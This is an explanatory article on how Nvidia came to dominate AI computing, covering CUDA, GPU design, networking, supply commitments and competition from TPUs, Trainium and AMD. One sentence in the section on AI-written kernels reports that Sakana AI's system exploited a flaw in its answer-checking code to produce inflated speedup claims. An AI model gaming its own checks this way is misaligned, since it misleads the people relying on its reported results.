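# Nvidia and its dominance in AI computing

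## How Nvidia moved from graphics chips to AI data centers

Nvidia is an American company that designs processors, networking equipment and software for artificial intelligence (AI). Its main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip originally designed to draw images that does many simple calculations at once. Developers have used Nvidia's GPUs to train most of today's large AI models, which means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well on example data. They also use the GPUs to run finished models, which is called inference. The company's newest data-center product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a rack that joins 72 GPUs to general-purpose processors (CPUs) and network switches. More than half of Nvidia's engineers work on software, according to its annual report for fiscal 2026 (Nvidia, 2026).

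Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of that revenue. The other $8.2 billion or so came from the rest of the business, including gaming cards, workstations and computers for cars (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, accounted for $60.1 billion of the data-center revenue, according to a summary of the company's filing (secwatch.observer, 2026, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*). The remaining $47.5 billion came from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises.

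Nvidia reached this scale recently. Its fiscal year ends in late January, so fiscal 2027 ends in January 2027. For fiscal 2017, Nvidia (2017) reported revenue of $6.91 billion, about 12 percent of it from data centers. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026) shows revenue of $215.9 billion for fiscal 2026, 90 percent of it from data centers. The table gives the series from the company's results.

| Period | Total revenue ($ billion) | Data-center revenue ($ billion) |
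|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2017 | 6.9 | 0.8 |
| Fiscal 2020 | 10.9 | 3.0 |
| Fiscal 2023 | 27.0 | 15.0 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 60.9 | 47.5 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 130.5 | 115.2 |
| Fiscal 2026 | 215.9 | 193.7 |
| Fiscal 2027, first quarter | 81.6 | 75.2 |
| Fiscal 2027, second quarter | 96.2 | 89.0 |
| Fiscal 2027, third quarter | 115.8 | 107.6 |

Nvidia's fastest growth began in fiscal 2024, its first full fiscal year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The technology Nvidia sold during the AI boom that followed was already more than fifteen years old.

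### From a failed first chip to programmable graphics

Jensen Huang, Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem founded Nvidia in April 1993 to make chips that would draw three-dimensional graphics on personal computers. Huang had worked at the chipmaker LSI Logic, while Malachowsky and Priem had worked at the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Huang became chief executive and has held the post since, apart from eleven days in November 2026.

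Nvidia's first chip, the NV1, went on sale in 1995 and nearly ended the company. It built objects out of curved surfaces, while most of the industry was settling on triangles. Microsoft then based Direct3D, the interface Windows games use to control graphics hardware, on triangles, and game developers had little reason to write for the NV1. Nvidia was also designing a console chip for Sega using the same approach. Huang told Sega that the design was a dead end and asked for the contract money anyway. Sega paid, which by Huang's account kept Nvidia going for about six months. The company dismissed more than half of its staff and put its remaining resources into a triangle-based chip, the RIVA 128, which came out in 1997 and sold about a million units in four months.

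In 1999 Nvidia launched the GeForce 256 and marketed it as the world's first GPU. Earlier consumer cards had filled in the pixels of a scene but left most of the geometry to the CPU. The GeForce 256 took over that work, including calculating where each corner of each triangle belongs on the screen and how much light falls on it.

The change that mattered most for AI came in 2001, when the GeForce 3 let developers write their own short graphics programs, called shaders, instead of choosing from a fixed set of effects. The chip ran a shader once for every corner of a shape or every pixel. Because the color of one pixel rarely depends on the color of its neighbor, the chip could run many copies of a shader at the same time. Scientists soon noticed that they could use shaders for calculations unrelated to images by encoding their data as textures and reading the results as colors. The method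 was awkward, but it worked well enough that Nvidia hired Ian Buck, who had built a programming language for it as a doctoral student at Stanford, to develop a proper system. This became CUDA, Nvidia's programming system and libraries for running general calculations on its GPUs.

### Why graphics hardware suits neural networks

A neural network is a series of layers, and most of the work in each layer is a matrix multiplication: the computer multiplies a table of inputs by a table of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If *A* and *B* are square tables with *n* rows and columns, the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the product *C* is

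*C*(*i*, *j*) = *A*(*i*, 1) × *B*(1, *j*) + *A*(*i*, 2) × *B*(2, *j*) + … + *A*(*i*, *n*) × *B*(*n*, *j*).

Each entry of *C* can be calculated without knowing any other entry, so a machine can compute them all at the same time, in any order. For *n* = 4,096, a plausible size for a layer in a language model, *C* has about 16.8 million entries. Each takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of about 69 billion of each. A CPU has a small number of powerful cores and devotes much of its area to finishing a single sequence of instructions quickly. A GPU fills that area with thousands of simple arithmetic units, which makes it much better suited to this formula than to running a word processor.

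CUDA lets a programmer exploit this without thinking about pixels. The programmer writes a kernel, a small program that runs in parallel across the chip, and writes it from the point of view of a single entry:

```
__global__ void matmul(const float *A, const float *B,
                       float *C, int n) {
    int row = blockIdx.y * blockDim.y + threadIdx.y;
    int col = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
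    if (row < n && col < n) {
        float sum = 0;
        for (int k = 0; k < n; k++)
            sum += A[row * n + k] * B[k * n + col];
        C[row * n + col] = sum;
    }
}
```

The first two lines of the body compute the row and column that this copy of the program handles. The loop implements the formula above. Nothing in the code refers to the other 16.8 million copies.

To run the kernel, the main program, which stays on the CPU, copies *A* and *B* into the GPU's memory and launches the kernel, specifying how many copies to run. CUDA calls each copy a thread and groups threads into blocks. With blocks of 16 by 16 threads, a 4,096 by 4,096 result needs 65,536 blocks. The GPU distributes these among its processing units, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors; its H100 chip of 2022 has 132 of them. Each multiprocessor divides its blocks into groups of 32 threads that carry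 out the same instruction at the same time on different data. When one group is waiting for numbers from memory, the multiprocessor switches to another that is ready, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. As blocks finish, new ones take their place until *C* is complete. Because the blocks do not depend on each other, the same kernel can run on a cheap chip with few multiprocessors or, faster, on an expensive one with many.

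This kernel is correct but slow, because each thread fetches a full row and a full column from memory, and 4,096 threads fetch the same number. A better version first copies 16-by-16 tiles of *A* and *B* into fast memory on the multiprocessor, where all 256 threads of a block can reuse them. This cuts traffic to main memory by a factor of 16. Such tuning takes expertise and differs from chip to chip, so Nvidia's engineers do much of it and ship the results as libraries.

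### What CUDA cost

Nvidia announced CUDA in November 2006, but for years very few customers had a use for it. Programmers would not learn a system that ran on few machines, and without programs nobody would buy the machines. Huang got around this by supporting CUDA on the GeForce cards that gamers were already buying, so that any student with a gaming computer could write programs for it. This required Nvidia to put circuits for CUDA into millions of chips whose buyers had not asked for them.

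In a 2023 speech to graduates of National Taiwan University, Huang recalled that CUDA's added cost was very high, that profits suffered for many years and that shareholders would have preferred a focus on profitability. Nvidia's accounts are partly consistent with this. Research and development spending rose from about $553 million in fiscal 2007 to $856 million in fiscal 2009, and a profit of $798 million in fiscal 2008 was followed by losses of $30 million in fiscal 2009 and $68 million in fiscal 2010. But those were also the years of the financial crisis and of an expensive defect in Nvidia's laptop chips, and the company did not report CUDA's costs separately, so it is hard to say how much CUDA reduced profits.

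### AlexNet

The large market came from neural networks, which few people at Nvidia had planned for. Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng showed in 2009 that a GPU could train some neural networks up to 70 times faster than a dual-core CPU, but few researchers were interested in neural networks then. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in the ImageNet competition, in which programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

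*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a 2012 paper by Krizhevsky and colleagues, describes a network with 60 million adjustable numbers and a training set of 1.2 million images. They trained it on two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The network did not fit on one card, so they put half of it on each and let the two halves exchange results only at certain layers. Training took between five and six days. The competition's main measure was an error rate, the share of images for which the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. Their entry's error rate was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which used other methods.

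The winning entry's error rate came from averaging the predictions of several networks, some of which had been trained on additional images. A single network of the basic design had a higher error rate, about 18 percent, but still did far better than the other entries. The result mattered for Nvidia because Krizhevsky and colleagues concluded that they could improve on it "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Researchers believed them, and the network, soon known as AlexNet, made a gaming card standard laboratory equipment.

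### Chips built for AI

Nvidia responded first with software. In 2014 it released cuDNN, a library of tuned kernels for the operations that neural networks use most. "cuDNN: Efficient Primitives for Deep Learning" reported that adding the library to Caffe, then a popular research program, made a standard model run 36 percent faster. Researchers could get good performance from a GPU without writing their own kernels, and over time Nvidia's software became an obstacle to rival chipmakers.

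In 2017 Nvidia released the V100, the first GPU with tensor cores. An ordinary arithmetic unit multiplies two numbers and adds a third. A tensor core does the same with matrices, which are tables of numbers, in this case 4 by 4, and performs 64 multiplications and additions in a single step. It takes 16-bit inputs, while scientific programs typically use 32 or 64 bits. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, and neural networks tolerate the rounding well.

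Later generations extended both ideas:

- The A100 (2020) let programs written for 32-bit numbers use the tensor cores with little or no change, and allowed operators to divide one chip among up to seven users.
- The H100 (2022) added 8-bit arithmetic and circuitry for the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.
- Blackwell (2024) joined two large pieces of silicon into one GPU, added 4-bit arithmetic, and came in liquid-cooled racks that link 72 GPUs and 36 of Nvidia's own Grace CPUs.
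- Vera Rubin, which began shipping in the quarter to October 2026, combines a new GPU with Vera, which the company describes as its first fully custom data-center CPU, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), a copy of the company's release.

Nvidia aims Vera Rubin largely at inference. It says the platform can cut the cost of producing a token, the word fragment a language model generates at each step, to as little as a tenth of Blackwell's. Nvidia also says that inference has overtaken training as the main use of its products. This is plausible given how many people now use AI, but outsiders cannot check it because, as Blackwood notes, the company does not report revenue from the two uses separately.

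### Why the network matters

Training AlexNet took only two gaming cards. Developers now train large models on thousands of GPUs, and at that scale the connections between chips can matter as much as the chips themselves.

The simplest way to share the work is to give every GPU a full copy of the model and a different portion of the training examples. Each GPU calculates how the weights should change to fit its examples. The GPUs then have to average these corrections before the next step can begin, so that all copies of the model stay identical. A training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times. In the usual method, each GPU sends 2*M*(*N* − 1)/*N* bytes per step, where *N* is the number of GPUs and *M* is the size of the corrections in bytes. When *N* is large, this is close to 2*M*, so adding more GPUs barely changes how much each one sends.

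This exchange limits how much adding GPUs speeds up training. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights and each correction takes two bytes, so *M* is 14 gigabytes. Each GPU must send about 28 gigabytes per step, which takes 0.56 seconds over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second. Suppose also that a single GPU would need 1,000 seconds to do the arithmetic for one step. With 100 GPUs, the arithmetic takes 10 seconds, so the exchange adds little to the total. With 10,000 GPUs, the arithmetic takes 0.1 seconds, but the exchange still takes more than half a second. Using 100 times as many GPUs therefore makes each step only about 16 times faster.

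Engineers reduce this problem by sending some corrections while the GPU is still computing others. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so developers split individual matrices across several chips, which must also exchange partial results within every layer. One slow link or faulty chip can delay all the rest.

Within a rack, Nvidia's GPUs communicate over NVLink, a connection the company designed itself, which in the Blackwell generation moves 900 gigabytes a second in each direction per GPU. Between racks, operators use slower networks of cables and switches. Nvidia entered that market by buying Mellanox, an Israeli company and the leading supplier of InfiniBand, a type of network that supercomputers had long relied on. It agreed to the acquisition in March 2019 and completed it in April 2020 for about $7 billion.

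Nvidia's acquisition of Mellanox looks cheap in hindsight. Nvidia reported in February that its networking revenue rose from $13.0 billion in fiscal 2025 to $31.4 billion in fiscal 2026. In the quarter to April 2026 alone, it was $14.8 billion, about a fifth of data-center revenue (Nvidia, 2026). Part of that growth came from NVLink rather than Mellanox, but the acquisition allowed Nvidia to sell a data center's processors and network as one product.

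In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to a larger deal, which failed, to buy the British chip designer Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion. Arm's processor designs are in nearly every smartphone, and it licenses them to many of Nvidia's competitors. Regulators in several countries objected, and the US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to block the purchase. Nvidia gave up in February 2022 and took a $1.35 billion charge. It still built its Grace CPU under license from Arm.

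### Who makes the chips

Nvidia has been fabless from the start, meaning it designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. The most important of these is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which has produced most of Nvidia's GPUs since the late 1990s. TSMC etches Nvidia's finished designs onto silicon wafers in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars.

An AI chip also needs memory close to the processor. To generate one token for one user, a GPU has to read nearly all of a model's weights. If a model takes up 70 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3,350 gigabytes a second, as it does on one version of the H100, reading the weights takes about 21 milliseconds. That limits the speed to just under 50 tokens a second, no matter how fast the chip does arithmetic. Operators partly get around this limit by using each read to serve many users. To speed up the reading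 itself, GPU makers use high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Only SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make it in quantity. In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced a multiyear technology partnership with SK hynix.

Joining the processor to the memory is a separate step called advanced packaging. In the process that Nvidia mainly uses, TSMC mounts both on a thin slab of silicon containing thousands of tiny wires, far more than an ordinary circuit board could hold. TSMC's packaging capacity has at times limited how many GPUs Nvidia could deliver, even when there was no shortage of processors. Electronics manufacturers such as Foxconn and Wistron then assemble the finished modules into servers and racks. Most of this supply chain is in Asia, but Nvidia has begun production in the United States, with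 TSMC making chips in Arizona, Amkor and SPIL packaging them, and Foxconn and Wistron assembling systems in Texas.

The arrangement spares Nvidia the cost of factories. At the end of July 2026, it had $14.3 billion of property and equipment on its books, after a quarter with $96.2 billion of revenue. But it has to reserve other firms' capacity well before it knows what it will sell. According to secwatch.observer, its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the quarter to October, more than three times that quarter's revenue.

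## The case that Nvidia's lead will last

People who expect Nvidia to keep its lead rarely base their argument on the GPU alone. In *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, the industry analyst Zeus Kerravala (2026) argued that the company's moat has always been the systems, software and supply chain around the chip, rather than the chip itself. "Moat" is investors' word for whatever keeps competitors from taking a company's customers or profits. Huang and Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, say much the same, and also cite the yearly product releases and the company's presence in every large cloud. None of the three is disinterested. Huang is one of Nvidia's largest shareholders, Kress receives most of her pay in stock, and Kerravala's firm, ZK Research, sells advice to technology vendors and their customers.

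### What it takes to leave CUDA

Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, an open-source framework that began at Meta, and on an Nvidia GPU PyTorch calls CUDA kernels. AMD and Google supply kernels for their own chips, so an ordinary PyTorch model may run on those chips after a few lines are changed. Moving kernels that a team wrote by hand for speed takes more work. The team has to rewrite them and then retune them, because a tile size that suits one chip's fast memory may waste another's. AMD's main data-center GPUs also run threads in groups of 64 instead of Nvidia's 32, so a kernel that relies on groups of 32 can run slowly or return wrong answers on them.

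Then the team has to retest everything. Different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, and an error too small to notice in one multiplication can ruin a training run weeks later. Huang relies heavily on this point. In *Jensen Huang*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that when a program fails, developers want to be confident that the fault lies in their own code and not in the large body of code beneath it. CUDA has been in use for nearly two decades, which has given Nvidia time to fix its bugs. Huang also pointed to the several hundred million Nvidia GPUs already in use, on which a developer's software can run without a rewrite.

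Patel replied that these advantages matter least to the biggest customers. Large AI developers already write their own kernels, often in Triton, a language from OpenAI. The programmer describes operations on whole tiles, and a compiler produces the code for Nvidia or AMD chips. Kernel writing also suits AI agents, because a computer can check each attempt by comparing the output with a known correct answer and timing the run.

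AI-written kernels improved quickly on published benchmarks. In early 2025 Anne Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford released KernelBench, which tests whether a model can replace 250 pieces of PyTorch code with faster kernels that return the same results. The best models of the time produced a correct kernel at least as fast as PyTorch's on fewer than a fifth of the tasks. A year later, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that their system, CUDA Agent, beat PyTorch's automatic optimizer on at least 90 percent of the tasks at each of three levels of difficulty. Coding agents have become much stronger since, so that figure probably understates what they can do now.

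However, both results come from Nvidia GPUs. They show that AI can write good code for Nvidia's chips, but not that it can move a whole system off them. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had made a matrix-multiplication kernel for a rival chip, Google's TPU, 23 percent faster on average. This cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main model, by only 1 percent, because one kernel is a small part of the job. Testing AI-written code also still takes work. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, announced speedups of 10 to 100 times in February 2025, but had to revise its claims after outside users found that its system had exploited a flaw in the code that checked the answers.

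Huang's answer is that Nvidia also uses AI to write kernels, and that its engineers know the hardware best. He told Patel that when they tune an AI lab's software, the lab's model often runs 50, 100 or even 200 percent faster. If so, their expertise is very valuable, but the labs must also have been leaving a lot of performance unused, and capable AI agents could find much of it without Nvidia's help. AI should help the makers of less popular chips more than it helps Nvidia, because a shortage of skilled programmers was a major obstacle for them.

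CUDA therefore protects Nvidia best among customers who would never write a kernel. Huang and Patel disagree about how many such customers there are, and neither gave a breakdown. Huang said that the big clouds rent most of their Nvidia GPUs to outside customers, who want CUDA. Patel countered that the largest of those customers are labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the resources to make other chips work.

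### Selling the whole rack

Nvidia's executives prefer to talk about racks rather than chips. The benefit of designing processors, links and software together is easiest to see with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token. When many people use the model at once, their tokens together use nearly all the experts, so the system has to read almost every weight at each step.

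At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up about 336 gigabytes. If it is spread over eight GPUs, each holds 42 gigabytes, which takes 5.2 milliseconds to read at 8,000 gigabytes a second. With 72 GPUs, each holds less than 5 gigabytes and can read it in about 0.6 milliseconds. But spreading the model out adds traffic between GPUs, because at almost every layer each token's data has to travel to the GPUs that hold its experts and back. Within a rack, this traffic can use NVLink. An operator who joins nine eight-GPU servers has to send much of it over a slower network, which can cancel the gain.

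A late 2025 comparison of Nvidia and AMD chips illustrates the effect. It used InferenceMAX, an open inference test run by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that sells its work to investors and companies. The test runs the same model on different chips with varying numbers of users and records how many tokens each GPU produces and how fast each user receives them. Signal65, a testing firm that does commissioned work for technology vendors, analyzed the results for DeepSeek-R1. At 75 tokens a second per user, each GPU in an Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack produced about 28 times as many tokens as an AMD MI355X. The Nvidia GPU cost roughly 1.9 times as much to rent, so its cost per token was about one-fifteenth of AMD's.

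The two chips read memory at about the same speed, so the gap must come mostly from the links and the software. But 75 tokens a second is a demanding target that favors the rack, and the gap was much smaller at lower speeds. AMD's chips were in eight-GPU servers, and AMD had announced its own 72-GPU rack for 2026. The test also left out Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, which may be the most important competitors. Huang complained to Patel that neither would take part in InferenceMAX. Their absence is a reason to doubt claims that they are cheaper than Nvidia's chips, but it does not show that Nvidia's chips are cheaper.

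The standard test for training is MLPerf, in which companies compete to train the same model to the same quality fastest. In the November 2025 round, Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, in 18.8 minutes with 2,560 Blackwell GPUs and in 10 minutes with 5,120. Doubling the number of GPUs made training about 1.9 times as fast, close to the ideal of twice as fast, even though thousands of chips had to constantly exchange results. Google and Amazon did not enter that round, so it provides little evidence of how Nvidia's systems compare with custom chips.

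Nvidia's claims about its own new products call for more caution. According to the transcript in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress told investors in August that Vera Rubin delivers tokens at one thirty-fifth the cost of Grace Blackwell Ultra, the previous generation. Elsewhere, the company advertises only a tenfold saving. These ratios depend heavily on the model and speed Nvidia picks for the comparison.

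According to FactSet's transcript, Kress estimated that Nvidia's potential revenue from a one-gigawatt data center has risen from about $18 billion with the Hopper generation to $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Part of the increase comes from CPUs and network equipment that customers used to buy from other companies. Huang added that customers can still mix and match parts, but that most have neither the skill nor the wish to do so.

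### Buying the supply chain in advance

A rival with an excellent design still needs TSMC's production lines, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Suppliers take years to add capacity and want assurance that someone will pay for it. When Nvidia promises to buy, they expand and reserve output for it, so later competitors have to wait or bid for what is left. Huang told Patel that suppliers invest on his word because they know he can sell what they make. Patel cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI chips would take 60 percent of the output of TSMC's N3 process in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027, with Nvidia as the largest customer.

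Nvidia's supply commitments grew from almost $100 billion in its filings at the time of that interview earlier in 2026 to $390 billion in October. Kress said in August that the largest portions fall within the first three years, and according to Kerravala she said in November that the agreements run to the end of the decade. Supply also currently limits Nvidia's growth. According to FactSet's record of the August call, she said customers' forecasts implied that revenue would double in fiscal 2028, but Nvidia had secured enough supply to grow by only about 70 percent. She raised that figure to about 75 percent in November.

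Huang told Patel that no bottleneck in chip production lasts more than two or three years once suppliers see the demand. If he is right, this advantage can last only until about 2029, when a competitor with enough money can get capacity. Advance orders also have not protected Nvidia from higher prices. Memory makers have raised their prices so sharply that Nvidia expects its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of goods) to fall from 74.8 percent in the October quarter to 71 or 72 percent in the quarter that ends in January.

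The same orders become a burden if demand falls. Nvidia's results and forecasts imply revenue of about $424 billion in fiscal 2027 and, with 75 percent growth, about $740 billion in fiscal 2028. At the gross margin Kress expects for fiscal 2028, Nvidia's cost of goods sold would be around $200 billion, so $390 billion of commitments would cover nearly two years of production. If revenue stayed at $424 billion, they would cover more than three years. Because Nvidia plans to replace its main product every year, it would be paying for parts for chips that customers no longer wanted. The estimate is rough, because some commitments are for capacity and suppliers may agree to change orders.

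When demand for gaming cards collapsed in 2022, Nvidia took charges of about $1.3 billion, mostly for excess inventory, in a quarter with revenue of $6.7 billion. Its commitments are now far larger, and they extend to customers as well as suppliers. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put the total at $540 billion. As GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* notes, the strategy secures capacity and customers but exposes Nvidia to the risk that its partners cannot pay.

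### A new generation every year, in every cloud

Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028. This schedule is hard to compete with, because a company that designs a chip to beat Nvidia's current product will probably face the next one by the time its own chip ships. In their interview, Huang challenged Patel to name another design team that a customer could bet its whole business on every year. So far Nvidia is keeping to the plan. Shilov reported that Vera Rubin brought in about $20 billion in its first quarter, and Kerravala noted that hyperscalers put it into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took.

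Nvidia also promotes its equipment as staying useful for years, which is hard to reconcile with such fast improvement. If each generation really cut the cost of a token by a factor of 35, the owners of older GPUs would struggle to compete. Kress says Nvidia's GPUs are fully used in every cloud. That may be because the gains are smaller in ordinary use, or because computing power is so scarce that customers will rent anything. Only the first explanation would still apply after the shortage ends.

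The wide availability of Nvidia's chips is a stronger argument. A startup that builds on Nvidia can move between Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and dozens of smaller clouds, or buy its own machines. Custom chips usually tie it to one or two providers. In August, Amazon agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, although it designs its own accelerator. Most buyers other than the hyperscalers have no interest in designing chips. According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia's data-center revenue from these other customers grew by 195 percent in the year to October, which implies growth of about 70 percent for the hyperscalers. These figures don't fully separate demand from the two groups, since Kress said that hyperscalers also rent capacity from some of the smaller clouds in the faster-growing group.

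Nvidia has also used its cash to extend this reach. In September 2026 it agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open AI models. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, gave the price as about $12.93 billion and wrote that more than 18 million people use the site to share more than 3 million models. He also promised that the site would keep supporting other companies' chips and would not require Nvidia hardware.

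*Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the price at about 86 times Hugging Face's revenue, so Nvidia is evidently paying for something other than current sales. Even if the promise is kept, owning the site would let Nvidia ensure that new open models run well on its chips from the day they are released. As of mid-November, the purchase had been agreed and announced but not completed.

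The deal with Groq, a startup, addressed a weakness in Nvidia's product line. Groq's chip keeps a model's weights in small, very fast memory on the chip itself, which lets it produce tokens for a single user much faster than a GPU can. In December 2025 Groq gave Nvidia a nonexclusive license to its technology. The companies did not announce a price, but CNBC reported that it was about $20 billion. Groq remained a separate company and can license the technology to others, but it lost much of its leadership to Nvidia, including its founder, Jonathan Ross.

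Nvidia had a product within a year. According to FactSet's transcript from August, the Groq 3 LPX rack was in full production, with the first volume shipments due later that quarter, and had generated tokens nearly four times as fast as the next best system in a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Huang expects it to remain a niche product because it serves fewer users at once and each token costs more.

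### Are free chips too expensive?

Huang made the most extreme version of the economic case at Stanford in March 2024, when he said that even free chips from Nvidia's rivals would be "not cheap enough", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says even free AI chips from his competitors can't beat*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang* reports his reasoning that the people who run data centers care about the total cost of operation, which depends on how soon the equipment starts work, how fast it runs, how busy it stays and how many jobs it can do. He later made a more modest claim on the podcast All-In, saying that free chips are too expensive "if you can't keep up with the state of the technology".

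Huang's own figures make it possible to test this. In August he put the cost of a one-gigawatt data center at about $60 billion, of which Nvidia's equipment accounts for about $40 billion. The other $20 billion goes on land, buildings, power and so on. Suppose a rival's equipment delivers a fraction *r* of Nvidia's output from the same site, with the same other costs. At a price of *P* billion dollars, its cost per unit of output matches Nvidia's when (20 + *P*)/*r* = 60, which gives

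*P* = 60*r* − 20.

A rival with 80 percent of Nvidia's output would have to charge $28 billion, 30 percent less than Nvidia. The break-even price falls to zero at one-third of Nvidia's output, so the claim is true only of rivals at or below that threshold. Other inputs do not change the threshold much. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang gave a total of $50 billion to $60 billion, including $15 billion to $17 billion for land, power and buildings, which puts the threshold between 25 and 34 percent. Adding five years of electricity to the original figures, about $3 billion at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, would raise the threshold from one-third to about 37 percent.

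Patel suggested that because Nvidia's gross margin is about 70 percent, a rival's chip could be up to 70 percent worse and still compete. That is too generous, since under the same formula a chip 70 percent worse would lose even if it were free. Huang answered that the firms that help customers design custom chips have margins of around 65 percent, so switching saves little. At a 75 percent margin, Nvidia's $40 billion of equipment costs it about $10 billion to make. A rival with the same costs and a 65 percent margin would charge about $29 billion, and its equipment would need 81 percent of the output of Nvidia's to compete, or half if it sold at cost.

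All of this assumes that a buyer with slower chips can compensate by building more data centers. Many buyers don't have enough power to do that. Huang argues that they therefore need to earn as much as possible from each gigawatt. Suppose the output of a full Nvidia site sells for *R* billion dollars over the equipment's life. A buyer who chooses a slower rival loses some of those sales, so the break-even price becomes *P* = 40 − (1 − *r*)*R*. The table compares the two cases, using an illustrative *R* of $120 billion, twice the cost of the site.

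| Rival's output relative to Nvidia's | Break-even price if the buyer can add sites ($ billion) | Break-even price if it cannot ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 40 |
| 80% | 28 | 16 |
| 67% | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | below 0 |
| 33% | 0 | below 0 |

While power is scarce and tokens are this profitable, a data center would make less profit with free chips than with Nvidia's if the free ones delivered less than two-thirds of the output. Huang told investors in August that he had heard of data centers earning back their cost in under a year. A site that kept earning at that rate for five years would bring in at least $300 billion, which would raise the threshold to 87 percent. His claim about free chips is much more reasonable during a shortage than it first sounds, but it depends on high token prices and scarce power, which Nvidia doesn't control.

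## The case that Nvidia's lead will erode

Most skeptics start by pointing out that Nvidia's largest customers have the most to gain from cheaper chips and are the best able to do without CUDA. They add that Nvidia's share of spending exaggerates its share of computing power, that its margins have begun to fall, and that part of its growth comes from buyers it helps to finance.

### The biggest buyers have alternatives

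Google has run AI on its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), since 2015, and trains its Gemini models on it. Amazon designs its own AI chip, Trainium, and rents it out through its cloud. AMD sells GPUs to any buyer, as Nvidia does. The leading AI developers have reserved gigawatts of computing capacity on all three companies' chips. By Nvidia's figures for one planned site, a gigawatt of electric power supports about 350,000 Nvidia GPUs.

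| Buyer | Chip | Planned capacity | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google TPU | Up to 1 million chips, over 1 gigawatt | October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Google TPU | About 3.5 gigawatts, from 2027 | April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium | Up to 5 gigawatts | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | Its own design, with Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | October 2025 |
| OpenAI | AMD GPUs | 6 gigawatts | October 2025 |
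| OpenAI | Amazon Trainium | 2 gigawatts | February 2026 |
| Meta | AMD GPUs | 6 gigawatts | February 2026 |

These plans stretch over several years and the companies may scale them back, but they are still large compared with the orders Nvidia has received. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments to Nvidia at about 12 gigawatts. OpenAI has announced 18 gigawatts with Broadcom, AMD and Amazon, so Nvidia would supply about 40 percent of the total.

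The cost of leaving CUDA is mostly fixed. A team has to rewrite and retest its kernels for a new chip whether it buys a thousand chips or a million. Suppose the engineers cost $500 million a year and the new chip cuts hardware spending by 20 percent. Switching then saves money for any buyer that would otherwise spend more than $2.5 billion a year on Nvidia's equipment. A startup with a $20 million hardware budget would save only $4 million on chips.

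A large lab also has less code to rewrite than its size suggests. It serves a handful of models, nearly all of them transformers, to millions of people, and a few kernels take up most of the running time. Because the lab knows what it will run, it can order a chip without the circuits it doesn't need.

On the August call, Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Huang why Nvidia was investing in OpenAI and Anthropic when both were designing their own chips. OpenAI had just claimed that its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Nvidia's Blackwell. Huang answered that many custom chips only do inference, and only for one cloud or service, while Nvidia's systems handle every stage of AI work and are available in every cloud. He said he was completely confident that both labs would remain customers for a long time.

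The first part of that answer doesn't fit TPUs or Trainium, since Google and Anthropic train large models on them. The second part is more convincing, since a lab with customers around the world will need to rent machines in many places. Huang also argued to Patel that Anthropic alone accounted for the growth of TPUs and Trainium. OpenAI's Trainium contract weakens that claim, although the alternatives still depend on very few buyers. AMD gave OpenAI and Meta each the right to buy up to 160 million of its shares at one cent per share as they meet certain targets, which suggests that its chips were not attractive enough on their own.

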